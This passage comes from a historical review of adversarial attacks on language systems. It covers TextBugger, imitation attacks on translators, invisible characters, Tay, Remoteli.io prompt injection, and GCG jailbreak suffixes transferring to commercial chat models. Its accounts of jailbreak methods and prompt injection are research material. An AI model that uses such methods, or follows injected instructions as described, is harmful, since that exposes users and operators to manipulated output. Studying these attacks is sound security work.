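The table shows results on film reviews for the first four services and on Wikipedia comments for Perspective. An attack succeeded if it changed the label. The last column shows how many attacks still worked after the researchers ran the altered texts through a Microsoft spelling checker.

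| Service | Success rate | Words changed | Success after spelling check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AWS | 100% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| IBM Watson | 97.1% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| Google Cloud | 70.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |
| Perspective | 60.1% | 5.6% | 35.6% |

An off-the-shelf spelling checker would therefore have stopped most of these attacks on sentiment services, though fewer of those on Perspective. The test did not include an attacker who knew about the checker. Such an attacker could use near-synonyms, since the checker corrected fewer than 10% of them.

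Attacks that the researchers prepared on their own models, without querying the target service, succeeded on 14.5% to 39.5% of reviews, depending on the model, dataset and service. The researchers reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problems in the next version. It is unclear whether they did, because nobody appears to have repeated the test on later versions, as Gröndahl and colleagues did for Perspective.

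In the TextBugger researchers' own check, people gave the correct label to 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the originals. *ReinforceBug* (2021) disputes the success rates on other grounds. When its researchers ran TextBugger on their own tasks, it altered more than 59% of the words on average, which any reader would notice. It also altered 97.67% of the web addresses in a collection of tweets. A message with a broken link is useless to a spammer who wants people to click the link, even if the message passes the filter.

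### Copying a translator in order to attack it

Online translators return a translation without a score, so an attacker cannot tell which edits are getting closer to an error. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, addressed this by building copies of three commercial services, Google, Bing and Systran. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to each service and trained their own models on the German translations. They estimated that the data for one copy could cost as little as $10.

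The researchers had full access to the copies, so they could use the gradient search that Eric Wallace and other colleagues had used for universal triggers. They then tried the successful attacks on the real services. In one test, the attacker chose a word in the German translation and tried to turn it into its opposite by changing the English. The last column is the product of the previous two and gives the share of all 200 test sentences on which the attack worked against the real service.

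| Service | BLEU, original | BLEU, copy | Attacks that worked on the copy | Of these, worked on the service | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |

Testing a candidate on the real service takes one query, so even a 10% rate would be enough for an attacker with many sentences to choose from. It would be less useful to an attacker who needs to corrupt one particular sentence.

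In another test, the researchers looked for nonsense that a service would translate as something vulgar or threatening. Attacks developed on the copy of Google's system worked on the real system 17.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for attacks developed on an ordinary translation model trained on public data.

Some phrases also caused errors in almost any sentence. One made Bing leave out both the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 test sentences. Another phrase changed Systran's translations so much that they had a BLEU score of only 5.46 against its original ones. Adding random word fragments instead left the score at about 60, so added nonsense alone does not explain the damage.

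Wallace and colleagues told all three companies about the weaknesses and gave them a possible defence, but their paper does not mention any replies. With this defence, the service replaces many of its translations with slightly different ones, chosen to mislead anyone training a copy. In a simulation, it cut the transfer rate from 38% to 27% at its strongest setting, but made translations slightly worse for every user.

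### Characters that readers cannot see

Computers store text as numbered characters, and some of these are invisible or look identical to others. The Latin and Cyrillic letters "a" have different numbers, for example. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used such characters to change what a model receives without changing what a person sees. When they replaced one "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic one, Google Translate gave the Russian word for "father". Similar changes lowered the toxicity score of an insult from 96.8% to 8.2%.

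"Bad Characters: Imperceptible NLP Attacks" describes attacks on open models and commercial services from Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, using only the systems' outputs. Every system was vulnerable to at least three of the paper's four kinds of hidden change, and three such changes to a text were enough to make most models useless. The text looks the same on screen, so these attacks preserve its meaning, which earlier attacks had struggled to do. They are also easier to block than well-chosen synonyms, because a developer can remove or convert the unusual characters before the model receives them. However, some languages and emojis need a few of those characters.

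Search engines had the same weakness. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same phrase with 250 invisible characters returned none until the researchers reported the problem. In the follow-up paper *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues showed that an attacker could use hidden characters to influence Google and Bing results for particular searches.

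Criminals had discovered these tricks years earlier. In July 2000 fraudsters collected passwords through a web address that imitated paypal.com, with a capital "I" in place of the final "l". *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes how phishers in late 2018 put invisible characters in malicious links to get past Microsoft's filters for Office 365. Also in 2018, developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed invisible characters in blackmail emails. Boucher and colleagues point out that filter engineers knew of the problem, but developers of language models had mostly ignored it.

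People have also evaded filters using only their knowledge of a language. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes how political activists in China replaced censored words on the social network Weibo with words that sound the same but are written differently. Readers understood the substitutes, but software searching for the censored words did not find them. In computer science terms, this is a black-box attack that must preserve meaning.

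### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that wrote like a young American. Users soon found that it would repeat whatever they asked it to, and used this to make it post racist and other abusive messages. Some of its offensive posts were its own replies rather than repetitions. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

Two days later Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised in a blog post. He blamed a coordinated attack by a small part of Tay's audience, who had exploited a vulnerability he did not specify. Microsoft had tested the bot and prepared for many kinds of abuse, he wrote, but had overlooked this one. Tay did not need to learn anything to repeat users' messages, and it is unclear from Microsoft's statement how much learning contributed to the bot's other offensive messages, though people often cite Tay as a bot that learned to be racist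 from its users.

The attack needed no expertise, and anyone who saw it work could copy it. It also took place in public, where each success encouraged more attempts.

### AI Dungeon and the misuse of GPT-3

AI Dungeon was a text adventure game made by Latitude. Players typed what their character did, and from 2020 paying players could have GPT-3 continue the story. OpenAI required companies that used GPT-3 to follow its content rules. In April 2021, after OpenAI found that some players were producing sexual stories involving children, Latitude introduced an automatic filter and said its staff might read flagged stories.

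Many players objected, partly because staff could now read private stories and partly because the filter made obvious mistakes, reportedly blocking a reference to an "8-year-old laptop". Like Perspective's developers, Latitude faced the problem that a filter relying on particular words misses some abuse and blocks harmless text.

The players who broke the rules may not have attacked anything in the technical sense, because GPT-3 was then a base language model and they had no refusals to overcome. The case is better evidence that some users will seek forbidden output than that they will develop methods to get it.

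The same caution applies to OpenAI's March 2022 account of misuse of GPT-3. The company had expected political disinformation to be a leading problem, but it reported stopping hundreds of people or groups who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Most of this misuse would have needed no adversarial example, since a spammer can ask for an advertisement in plain words.

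### Prompt injection in September 2022

By 2022 OpenAI had trained newer versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions, and developers built products by writing an instruction and adding each user's text to it. A translation product, for example, might send the model "Translate the following text" followed by the user's text. The model receives both as one string of tokens, with nothing that reliably marks where the developer's words end and the user's begin. If the user's text contains a new instruction, the model may follow that instead.

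In mid-September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter of inputs that made GPT-3 ignore its original instructions. Within a day, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection", after SQL injection, a long-established attack in which text typed into a website's form runs as a database command. Days later, Twitter users tried prompt injection against a GPT-3 bot that a jobs website, Remoteli.io, used to reply to posts about remote work. They got the bot to reveal its original instructions and to claim responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Hundreds of people tried it, according to press reports, and the bot soon went offline.

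The security company Preamble later said it had found the weakness and reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022. Neither that report nor earlier research on adversarial text protected the jobs bot. Its attackers used ordinary English and could see immediately whether a message had worked.

### How often people attacked

People attacked deployed systems, from spam filters to the jobs bot, mostly by hand, with tricks they could explain in a sentence. The published accounts of these cases do not describe anyone using HotFlip, TextFooler or a similar program. Some attackers may have used one anyway, because a spammer who succeeded with such a program would have no reason to announce it, and the victim would see only odd spellings, which people also produce by hand.

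Case reports cannot show how common attacks were. Calculating a rate requires both the number of attacks and the number of times people used the service, and companies rarely published either. OpenAI's "hundreds", for instance, counts only the people or groups it caught, and the company did not compare the figure with the number of GPT-3's users. A filter's records also don't show which attacks succeeded, because they list any comment that got past the filter as harmless.

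Press coverage skews the record further, because journalists report on bots that insult people but not on bots that resist provocation or that nobody tries to provoke. The researchers' figures don't show how common attacks were either. TextBugger's 100% success rate on Amazon's service, for example, measures only how vulnerable the service was to one program in 2018.

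## How the older attacks fared against chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, unlike most of the systems that researchers attacked before 2023. The existing search methods mostly failed against one such model in 2023, but a modified version succeeded within weeks. Researchers continued to use token gradients, transfer between models and tests written by language models, but they mostly abandoned limits on how far an attacker may alter a text and the use of a changed label as the measure of success.

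### ARCA, the strongest search of early 2023

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, introduced a search called ARCA to help developers find failures before releasing a model. It can look for a prompt and an output at the same time, such as a harmless prompt about a celebrity that the model continues with an insult. The program looks for the prompt x and output o that maximise

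φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

The score φ is high when the pair shows the kind of failure the researchers want to find. The second term is high when the model is likely to continue x with o, and λ sets its weight. Without this term, the program could pick an insult that the model would never write.

ARCA builds on HotFlip and the universal trigger search, with two changes:

- HotFlip's estimate uses the slope at the current token, which is a poor guide to distant replacements. ARCA averages the slopes at several randomly chosen tokens.
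- When the program changes a token in the output, the gradient of log p reflects only the effect on later tokens. It ignores how likely the model is to write the new token in the first place, and for the last token it is zero. ARCA calculates this missing part exactly.

Jones and colleagues compared ARCA with AutoPrompt and with GBDA, which adjusts the probabilities of many possible texts at once. They used each method to search for prompts that would make GPT-2 write particular three-token toxic phrases. Among the phrases for which at least one method found a prompt, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. When the task was to find a harmless prompt with any toxic continuation, ARCA succeeded reliably and AutoPrompt never did. However, these tests used base language models, and the attacker controlled the whole prompt.

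### Testing ARCA and GBDA on a chat model

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested ARCA and GBDA under conditions closer to a real chat service. Chat software adds a marker after the user's message to open the assistant's turn, and the user cannot change this marker. The attacker's text is therefore further from the reply it has to influence than in the tests by Jones and colleagues.

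Each test began with a harmless conversation, to which the attack could add up to 30 tokens to make the model write a chosen toxic text of one to three tokens. An attack counted as successful if this text appeared anywhere in the reply. Carlini and colleagues did not test HotFlip or universal triggers separately because they considered ARCA a more general and stronger version of both.

The older attacks were tested on GPT-2, Meta's LLaMA, and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained further as a chat model meant to avoid toxic replies. The table shows the success rates with the attack text placed before or after the user's question.

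| Model | Safety training | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | No | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | Yes | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

ARCA succeeded far more often on LLaMA than on Vicuna when the attack text came after the question, which suggests that Vicuna's extra training helped it resist the attack. ARCA rarely succeeded on either model when the text came before the question, so LLaMA's low score cannot be due to safety training. The search may have been too weak to control a reply from that far away.

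The count of successes was also slightly too high, because in fewer than ten cases the reply contained the target text but was not really abusive. In one of these, Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was joking.

### Why a failed attack did not prove safety

Vicuna's numbers were low either because few or no inputs could make it write the toxic text, or because the searches missed inputs that could. Carlini and colleagues tested the searches on problems they knew had a solution.

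The researchers took the start of a text from Wikipedia, tried up to a million different token sequences in front of it, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next each time. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama", but a few sequences lead it to write something else, such as a closing bracket. They picked outputs that occurred about once in a million tries and tested whether ARCA and GBDA could find any sequence that produced them.

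The basic tests allowed the attacks 2 to 20 tokens. Carlini and colleagues then repeated the tests with more tokens, which should have made the search easier.

| Tokens allowed | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

The brute-force search had already found a solution to every problem, so a perfect search would score 100%. ARCA failed to solve almost nine in ten of them at first, and more than two-thirds even with ten times as many tokens. Its failure on Vicuna was therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was safe.

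The test used only GPT-2 and its target outputs were not toxic, so it does not show that harmful inputs existed for Vicuna. Those outputs were also harder to produce than the toxic phrases, which ARCA could get from GPT-2 most of the time.

Attacks with images gave more direct evidence. Carlini and colleagues attacked three open systems that accepted images as well as text, some of them built on Vicuna. These systems turn an image into embeddings, which the language model processes along with the embeddings of the user's words. In every test, the standard gradient method for images made the system produce the chosen toxic text.

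Some embeddings could make these models write abuse, although embeddings made from an image may not match any text. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better way of searching for text prompts would also succeed.

### The return of gradient search

The next month, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provided evidence for the conjecture. It described an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both papers.

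GCG, which builds on HotFlip's gradient estimate and on AutoPrompt, looks for a string of tokens that makes a chat model comply with a harmful request when a user adds the string to it. Looking for a single string that works with many requests resembles the search for universal triggers. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that all the main parts of their method already existed in similar forms, and attributed its success to how they combined them.

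GCG also had an easier goal. Carlini and colleagues had tried to force particular abusive words into a harmless conversation. In GCG's main test, the user's request already asks for the harmful content, and any real attempt to comply counts as a success. The search only has to move the model from refusing to agreeing, and the model then tends to continue by itself.

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with older methods on the smallest versions of Vicuna and Llama 2's chat model, each with 7 billion parameters. In the first test, the attack had to make the model write an exact harmful text. In the second, it searched for a separate string for each harmful request. In the third, it searched for one string using 25 requests, and that string was then tried on 100 new ones.

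| Model | Method | Exact text | One string per request | One string, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | GBDA (2021) | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| | AutoPrompt (2020) | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| | GCG (2023) | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 2 | GBDA (2021) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | AutoPrompt (2020) | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| | GCG (2023) | 57% | 56% | 84% |

AutoPrompt's search dates from 2020, but it did almost as well as GCG at making Vicuna comply with harmful requests. The choice of goal mattered more there than GCG's improvements to the search. Those improvements mattered more on Llama 2, where AutoPrompt's string worked on 35% of new requests and GCG's on 84%. AutoPrompt also benefited from the rest of the 2023 set-up, so the table does not show what an attacker could have done with the 2020 paper alone.

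Zou, Wang and colleagues report in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later account on a security company's website, that the paper was cited more than 400 times within a year. They credit it with starting a rush of research on attacks and defences.

### Transfer to commercial models

Zou and colleagues also used open models to find strings, which they then tried on commercial models, much as researchers had earlier attacked copies of online translators. Jones and colleagues had already found limited transfer between base models. Of 100 prompts that made GPT-2 write toxic text, about 20 also made a version of GPT-3 do so.

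The table shows how often five commercial models complied with 388 harmful requests. The middle column gives the rate for a single string found using versions of two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of several strings worked.

| Model | Request alone | With one string | With any of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
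| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column better measures the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, but it overstates how well a typical string transfers. PaLM 2's figures are also inflated because the researchers checked eight replies to each prompt and counted the attack as a success if any of them complied.

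Zou and colleagues pointed out that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why strings found on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5. The attacks rarely succeeded on Claude 2, perhaps partly because a separate filter screened users' messages.

Later tests found less transfer. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested such strings on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. Models trained on people's preferences between answers were extremely hard to attack, even when the search for strings used the target model itself. Models trained only on examples of good answers were much more vulnerable, even when the requests covered new subjects.

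GCG's high success rate on Llama 2 has also been hard to match. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on the same small version of Llama 2 with 520 requests, and a human annotator judged 4.2% of the replies to be successful attacks. None of the study's eight automatic judges gave a rate above 7.7%, so a stricter definition of success cannot explain most of the difference from 84%. The two teams may have set up the search differently. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and describe automated attacks as slow, expensive and dependent on careful tuning.

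### Generated tests and human attackers

Using one language model to attack another has become a large field. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 automated attack methods on 33 models and defences, including token searches from before ChatGPT and attacks written by language models, as in the DeepMind study of February 2022. No attack or defence worked well in every case, and larger models were not more robust than smaller ones. More recent programs also revise their own methods, as in *AutoRISE* (2026), where an AI coding agent rewrites the program that generates the attacks.

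People were still better attackers than automated searches in a 2025 comparison. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with automated searches and a competition that drew more than 500 people. On a selected set of tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. The comparison favours the people because it pools many attackers' efforts against one program, but it shows that the program missed attacks that people could find.

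The automated searches still broke most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates against the majority had been near zero in the original tests. Those tests had mostly reused old attack prompts or run general-purpose searches without adapting them to the defence. Some of the defences relied on training with a fixed collection of known attacks, a method that had also given poor protection against word swaps and distractor sentences.

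### Limits on changes and measures of success

Attacks on classifiers needed a perturbation constraint because a large edit could change the correct label. Zou and colleagues argue that attacks seeking harmful content from a chat model don't need one, because no added text makes it acceptable for the model to give that content. The attacker can add anything, including nonsense, so the earlier work on synonyms and sentence similarity is of little use for these attacks.

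Carlini and colleagues note that an attack may have to meet stricter conditions, such as going unnoticed, when the attacker and the user are different people. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in an email that the user's AI assistant will process.

Measuring success has become harder. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label changes, which software can check exactly. For N attacks on a chat model, Mazeika and colleagues define the attack success rate as

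ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here xᵢ is an attack, f(xᵢ) is the model's reply, and y is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants. The function c is 1 if the reply shows that behaviour and 0 if it does not. Researchers have to choose c, which is usually another model or a list of phrases that signal a refusal. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens the model could write altered some success rates by up to 30%, because a model may begin to comply and refuse later, or the reverse.

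Wan and colleagues applied eight automatic judges to the same 1,040 replies to GCG attacks. The judges agreed on 928 of them, nearly all failures. The other 112 replies included 39 of the 48 that the human annotator counted as successes, so the judges disagreed most about the cases that determine the success rate.

Two of the judges even ranked the target models in opposite orders:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
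|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |

HarmBench's classifier missed many replies that contained fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's service flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the human annotator considered harmless, and 32 of these were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The human labels came from one person, so they are not definitive either. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

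## Why the research stayed at the margins before ChatGPT

Nobody appears to have published reliable yearly counts of papers on text attacks or of citations to them, or compared such counts with those for image attacks and, after 2022, jailbreaks. The belief that the subject was marginal before ChatGPT therefore rests on partial figures and the impressions of people who worked on it.

Wang and colleagues had found 47 papers on adversarial text by the end of November 2019. They compared these with a list of papers on adversarial examples of all kinds, including images and audio. They still called research on text rare, although publications had increased sharply over three years.

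The gap between image and text research is clearest for defences. In July 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues) cited 70 papers that tried to make models secure against small changes to an input, a literature that began with image recognition. Sixteen months later, Wang and colleagues knew of only one paper that specialised in defences for text models. The two lists used different criteria, so the exact ratio means little, but the criteria alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

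Figures from after 2022 are just as patchy. GCG received more than 400 citations in its first year, according to its creators, but there is no comparable figure for HotFlip or TextFooler. A count of papers would also depend heavily on the search. For *Adversarial natural language processing*, Shaw, Ansari and Ekin (2025) searched for work from 2018 to 2024 using a few phrases, left out preprints with fewer than 50 citations, and acknowledged that they had ignored synonyms such as "text mining". A search for "adversarial" would also miss many papers on toxicity. Research on language models as a whole grew after 2022 too, so a rise in jailbreak papers would not prove that attacks took up a larger share of it.

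Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that attacks on text were a popular topic among language researchers and that Jia and Liang's paper had quickly attracted attention. But the research was small compared with the work on images, and it had little visible effect on commercial products or on the people who attacked them.

### Attackers with nothing to gain

One possible reason is that nobody outside a laboratory stood to gain from the failures researchers studied. Gilmer and colleagues made this argument about defence papers in general. They sorted attacks by what the attacker was allowed to submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

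| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody could detect | None found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, altered to evade a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face recognition and guards |
| Any input that carries certain content | Spam or malware |
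| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Gilmer and colleagues found that nearly every defence paper they surveyed gave the attacker a random example and allowed only a small change to it. Real attackers may prefer a subtle change, but they will make an obvious one if it works. A common example in these papers was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that knocking the sign over is easier, always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

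Most character and word attacks on text belong in the second row of the table. The attacker starts with a review from a dataset and has to alter it while preserving its sentiment. It is hard to think of anyone who needs to do this. A seller who wants a rival's product marked down can write an openly negative review instead of altering a positive one to fool the classifier.

Researchers also mostly chose tasks that few real attackers targeted. Zhang and colleagues' table of representative work lists eight papers that tested sentiment analysis and one that tested spam detection.

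An attacker who can submit any text may not need a search method. Gilmer and colleagues described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake. If a classifier mislabels 8% of ordinary texts and its errors are independent, the chance that it mislabels at least one of 20 texts is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, as Huang and colleagues' verifiable training did, makes this attack easier.

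Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, explained in the same paper why he disagreed with this part of the argument. He thought the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He also suggested choosing a defence according to how often attackers are likely to be present.

If all errors are equally costly, the calculation is simple. Suppose that a defence loses c points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points on attacked ones. It is worth using when attacks make up more than this share of the inputs:

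c / (c + g)

Pruthi and colleagues' neutral-word defence lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews by 2.0 points and raised its accuracy under a one-letter attack by 29.2 points. The defence would therefore be worth using if attacks made up more than about 6.4% of inputs (2.0 / 31.2). Gilmer and colleagues give a threshold of 7.1% for one image defence. Companies rarely published how often people attacked their services, so outsiders could not tell whether attacks on a text classifier were frequent enough to approach such a threshold.

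Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) made a similar objection to research on text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*. They wrote that most papers mixed up four uses of adversarial examples: testing security, evaluating models, explaining them and producing extra training data. They wanted security papers to use security tasks and start from real attackers' goals. They collected suitable datasets under the name Advbench and proposed an attack based on simple rules of thumb, which they reported was more practical than earlier methods. Chen submitted the paper on 19 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so researchers were still making this complaint five years into the research.

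The lack of realistic attackers better explains why companies showed little interest. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that had secured a real system using the usual rules, which limited attackers to small changes. The lack of realistic attackers cannot explain why text research was smaller than image research, which had the same weakness and still grew quickly.

### Models with no rules to break

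A jailbreak requires a model that refuses some requests, and before 2022 most language models that researchers could attack were base models, which had not been trained to refuse. If GPT-2 continued an insult with another insult, it was doing what it had been trained to do. When an attack made a classifier mislabel a film review, the error also broke no rule and harmed nobody.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that there are some answers that a chat model should never give, whatever the input. A user who gets instructions for building a bomb can therefore tell that the attack worked without a dataset of correct labels.

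Early research on adversarial attacks on text paid little attention to systems that write freely. Zhang and colleagues' table of representative work lists only one paper on dialogue systems. They also found no tests of two newer kinds of text generator, and suggested this might be because these models are difficult to train.

Some earlier systems did have rules. Comment filters blocked abuse, and several chatbots had safety filters before 2022. Other models could also cause harm, as when GPT-2 reproduced people's contact details or a mistranslation led to an arrest. The absence of refusals explains why jailbreaks came late, but not why attacks on filters remained a small subject, since people had good reasons to evade them.

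### Edits that readers notice

Zhang and colleagues thought most of the attacks they reviewed would be hard to use against a real system. Readers notice misspelled words and broken grammar, and a company can run a spelling or grammar checker before its model receives the text. Zhang and colleagues considered such conspicuous edits acceptable only for making a model more robust. Few of the papers they reviewed had dealt with edits that change the correct answer.

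Later studies with human readers, such as the one by Dyrmishi and colleagues, supported much of this criticism. Invalid examples made the published success rates less convincing, and developers had less reason to worry about an attack once they learned that it rarely worked under strict rules about preserving meaning.

The visibility of the edits is a weaker explanation, because an edit has to go unnoticed only if somebody who would object is likely to read it. The strings that GCG produces are obvious nonsense, yet they started a rush of research in 2023. The person who adds such a string to a request wants the answer, so there is nobody to deceive. Some older attackers didn't need to hide their edits from their audience either. People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind a cropped picture, and readers on Weibo understood the substitutes for censored words.

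In 2021, Boucher and colleagues showed that invisible characters could also fool a model without changing a text's appearance or meaning. There is no sign that their paper drew anything like the response to GCG, which suggests that conspicuous edits were not the main obstacle to wider attention.

### Attacks used to test models

Many researchers may not have intended their attacks to contribute to security. Zhang and colleagues defined the aim of an attack as examining a model's robustness. They noted that much of the work that followed Jia and Liang's had this aim and was not meant to produce practical attacks. The purpose is also clear from some titles, such as *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* and *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*.

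The software that researchers shared served the same purpose. *TextAttack* lists its uses as comparing published attacks on standard models and datasets, developing new attacks quickly, and producing training data. To produce training data, the toolkit uses an attack's permitted edits and the constraints on them but leaves out its goal and search method, so developers can alter texts without attacking any model.

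The small number of defence papers also fits this explanation, because people who want to secure a system usually care about defences. But the count by Wang and colleagues understates the interest in defence, since many attack papers also tried adversarial training.

Security did motivate some of the work. Wang and colleagues warned about manipulated reviews, and *TextBugger* attacked commercial services and reported the weaknesses to the companies. Chen and colleagues' complaint that papers mixed several purposes therefore describes the field better than the claim that nobody was interested in security.

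If evaluation was the main purpose, the research did reach its intended audience, the people who build and test language models. Researchers began using adversarial data collection to design benchmarks, as *Adversarial NLI* and *Dynabench* show. Spam filter engineers and security teams at technology companies had less reason to read these papers.

### Who could use the models

The public had little access to the strongest language models before ChatGPT. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest version at first, because it was concerned about misuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. It never released GPT-3's parameters. Developers could apply to use GPT-3 through OpenAI's servers from June 2020, with a waiting list until November 2021. ChatGPT was free to anyone who signed up, and OpenAI's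 chief executive, Sam Altman, announced after five days that it had passed a million users.

Researchers had plenty of models to attack. Google released BERT's parameters in 2018, and anyone with suitable hardware could run the full GPT-2 from the end of 2019. GPT-2's staged release did delay some experiments. Wallace and colleagues tested their trigger for racist output on the two smallest versions, the only ones available until August 2019.

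In some ways, researchers had better access before ChatGPT than after it. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), earlier robustness research generally used open models and white-box attacks, while research on large language models often targets proprietary systems through their outputs. The number of researchers attacking language models seems to have grown even as the leading models' parameters became harder to obtain, so a lack of access cannot have been the main obstacle.

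Public access is a more plausible factor, because it let many more people try attacks and share the results, but it was probably not enough by itself. AI Dungeon players could use GPT-3 from 2020, but the model did not refuse their requests. Anthropic's assistant did refuse some requests in 2022, but only staff and paid workers attacked it. The Remoteli.io bot of September 2022 was open to everyone and had instructions that users could override, and hundreds of people reportedly attacked it within days.

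These cases suggest that attacks spread when a system has both a large audience and a rule that users can tell they have broken. Three cases are too few to establish this. ChatGPT's release does not establish it either, because it introduced a free service and a model trained to refuse at the same time.

### Spammers, moderators and laboratory red teams

People were dealing with adversarial text long before 2017. Gilmer and colleagues point out that email spam is decades older than research on small changes to images, and that spam filtering is valuable enough to attract motivated attackers and defenders. They exclude research on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism because much of it began with a real attacker.

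Gilmer and colleagues cite work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley as a good example of research on a real attack. Sculley's team noticed that spammers were deliberately misspelling words that filters associate with spam, and designed a filter that resisted this trick. The filter still made mistakes, and an attacker with no limits could have beaten it, but Gilmer and colleagues thought the work made sense because spammers were using the trick at the time.

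Gilmer and colleagues explain that companies often deploy statistical malware detectors on the assumption that a determined attacker can fool them. A detector may look only for known malware used by unsophisticated attackers, or sort suspicious files so that experts can examine them sooner. These companies therefore learn little from a paper showing that another classifier is vulnerable.

Gilmer and colleagues cite a review by Biggio and Roli, which found that newer research on small changes to neural networks' inputs had mostly developed separately from this older work, although both fields studied models under attack. This separation helps explain why methods such as HotFlip had little influence on people who ran filters. They already had attackers to study and methods of their own, while the newcomers mostly tested their attacks on film reviews and news items.

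Evading filters was an established problem, and only the academic work on neural text models was marginal. AI laboratories were also worried about chatbots before ChatGPT's release increased their concern. Facebook paid people to attack a safety classifier in 2019, and DeepMind and Anthropic published red-teaming studies in 2022.

The laboratories' concerns showed more continuity than their methods. Their red teams mostly used people or language models to write readable attacks. They made little use of the older search methods, most of which did poorly against chat models in the first tests of 2023. A company could therefore take attacks on its chatbot seriously in 2022 without paying much attention to word swaps or trigger phrases.

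### Clear rules and vague ones

Gilmer and colleagues criticised the small-change rule but recognised that it had helped image research grow. Everyone could use the same limit on the size of a change and report accuracy under attack, so a new paper had a number to beat. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had introduced the rule as an easily measured toy problem, hoping that solutions would also work on other problems.

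That hope was still unfulfilled in 2018. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for images of handwritten digits by changing only unimportant background pixels. People could still read the digits, but the defence failed completely. In another test, they drew a line at a random angle across each image, which required no knowledge of the model. Half of these attacks caused an error within six queries.

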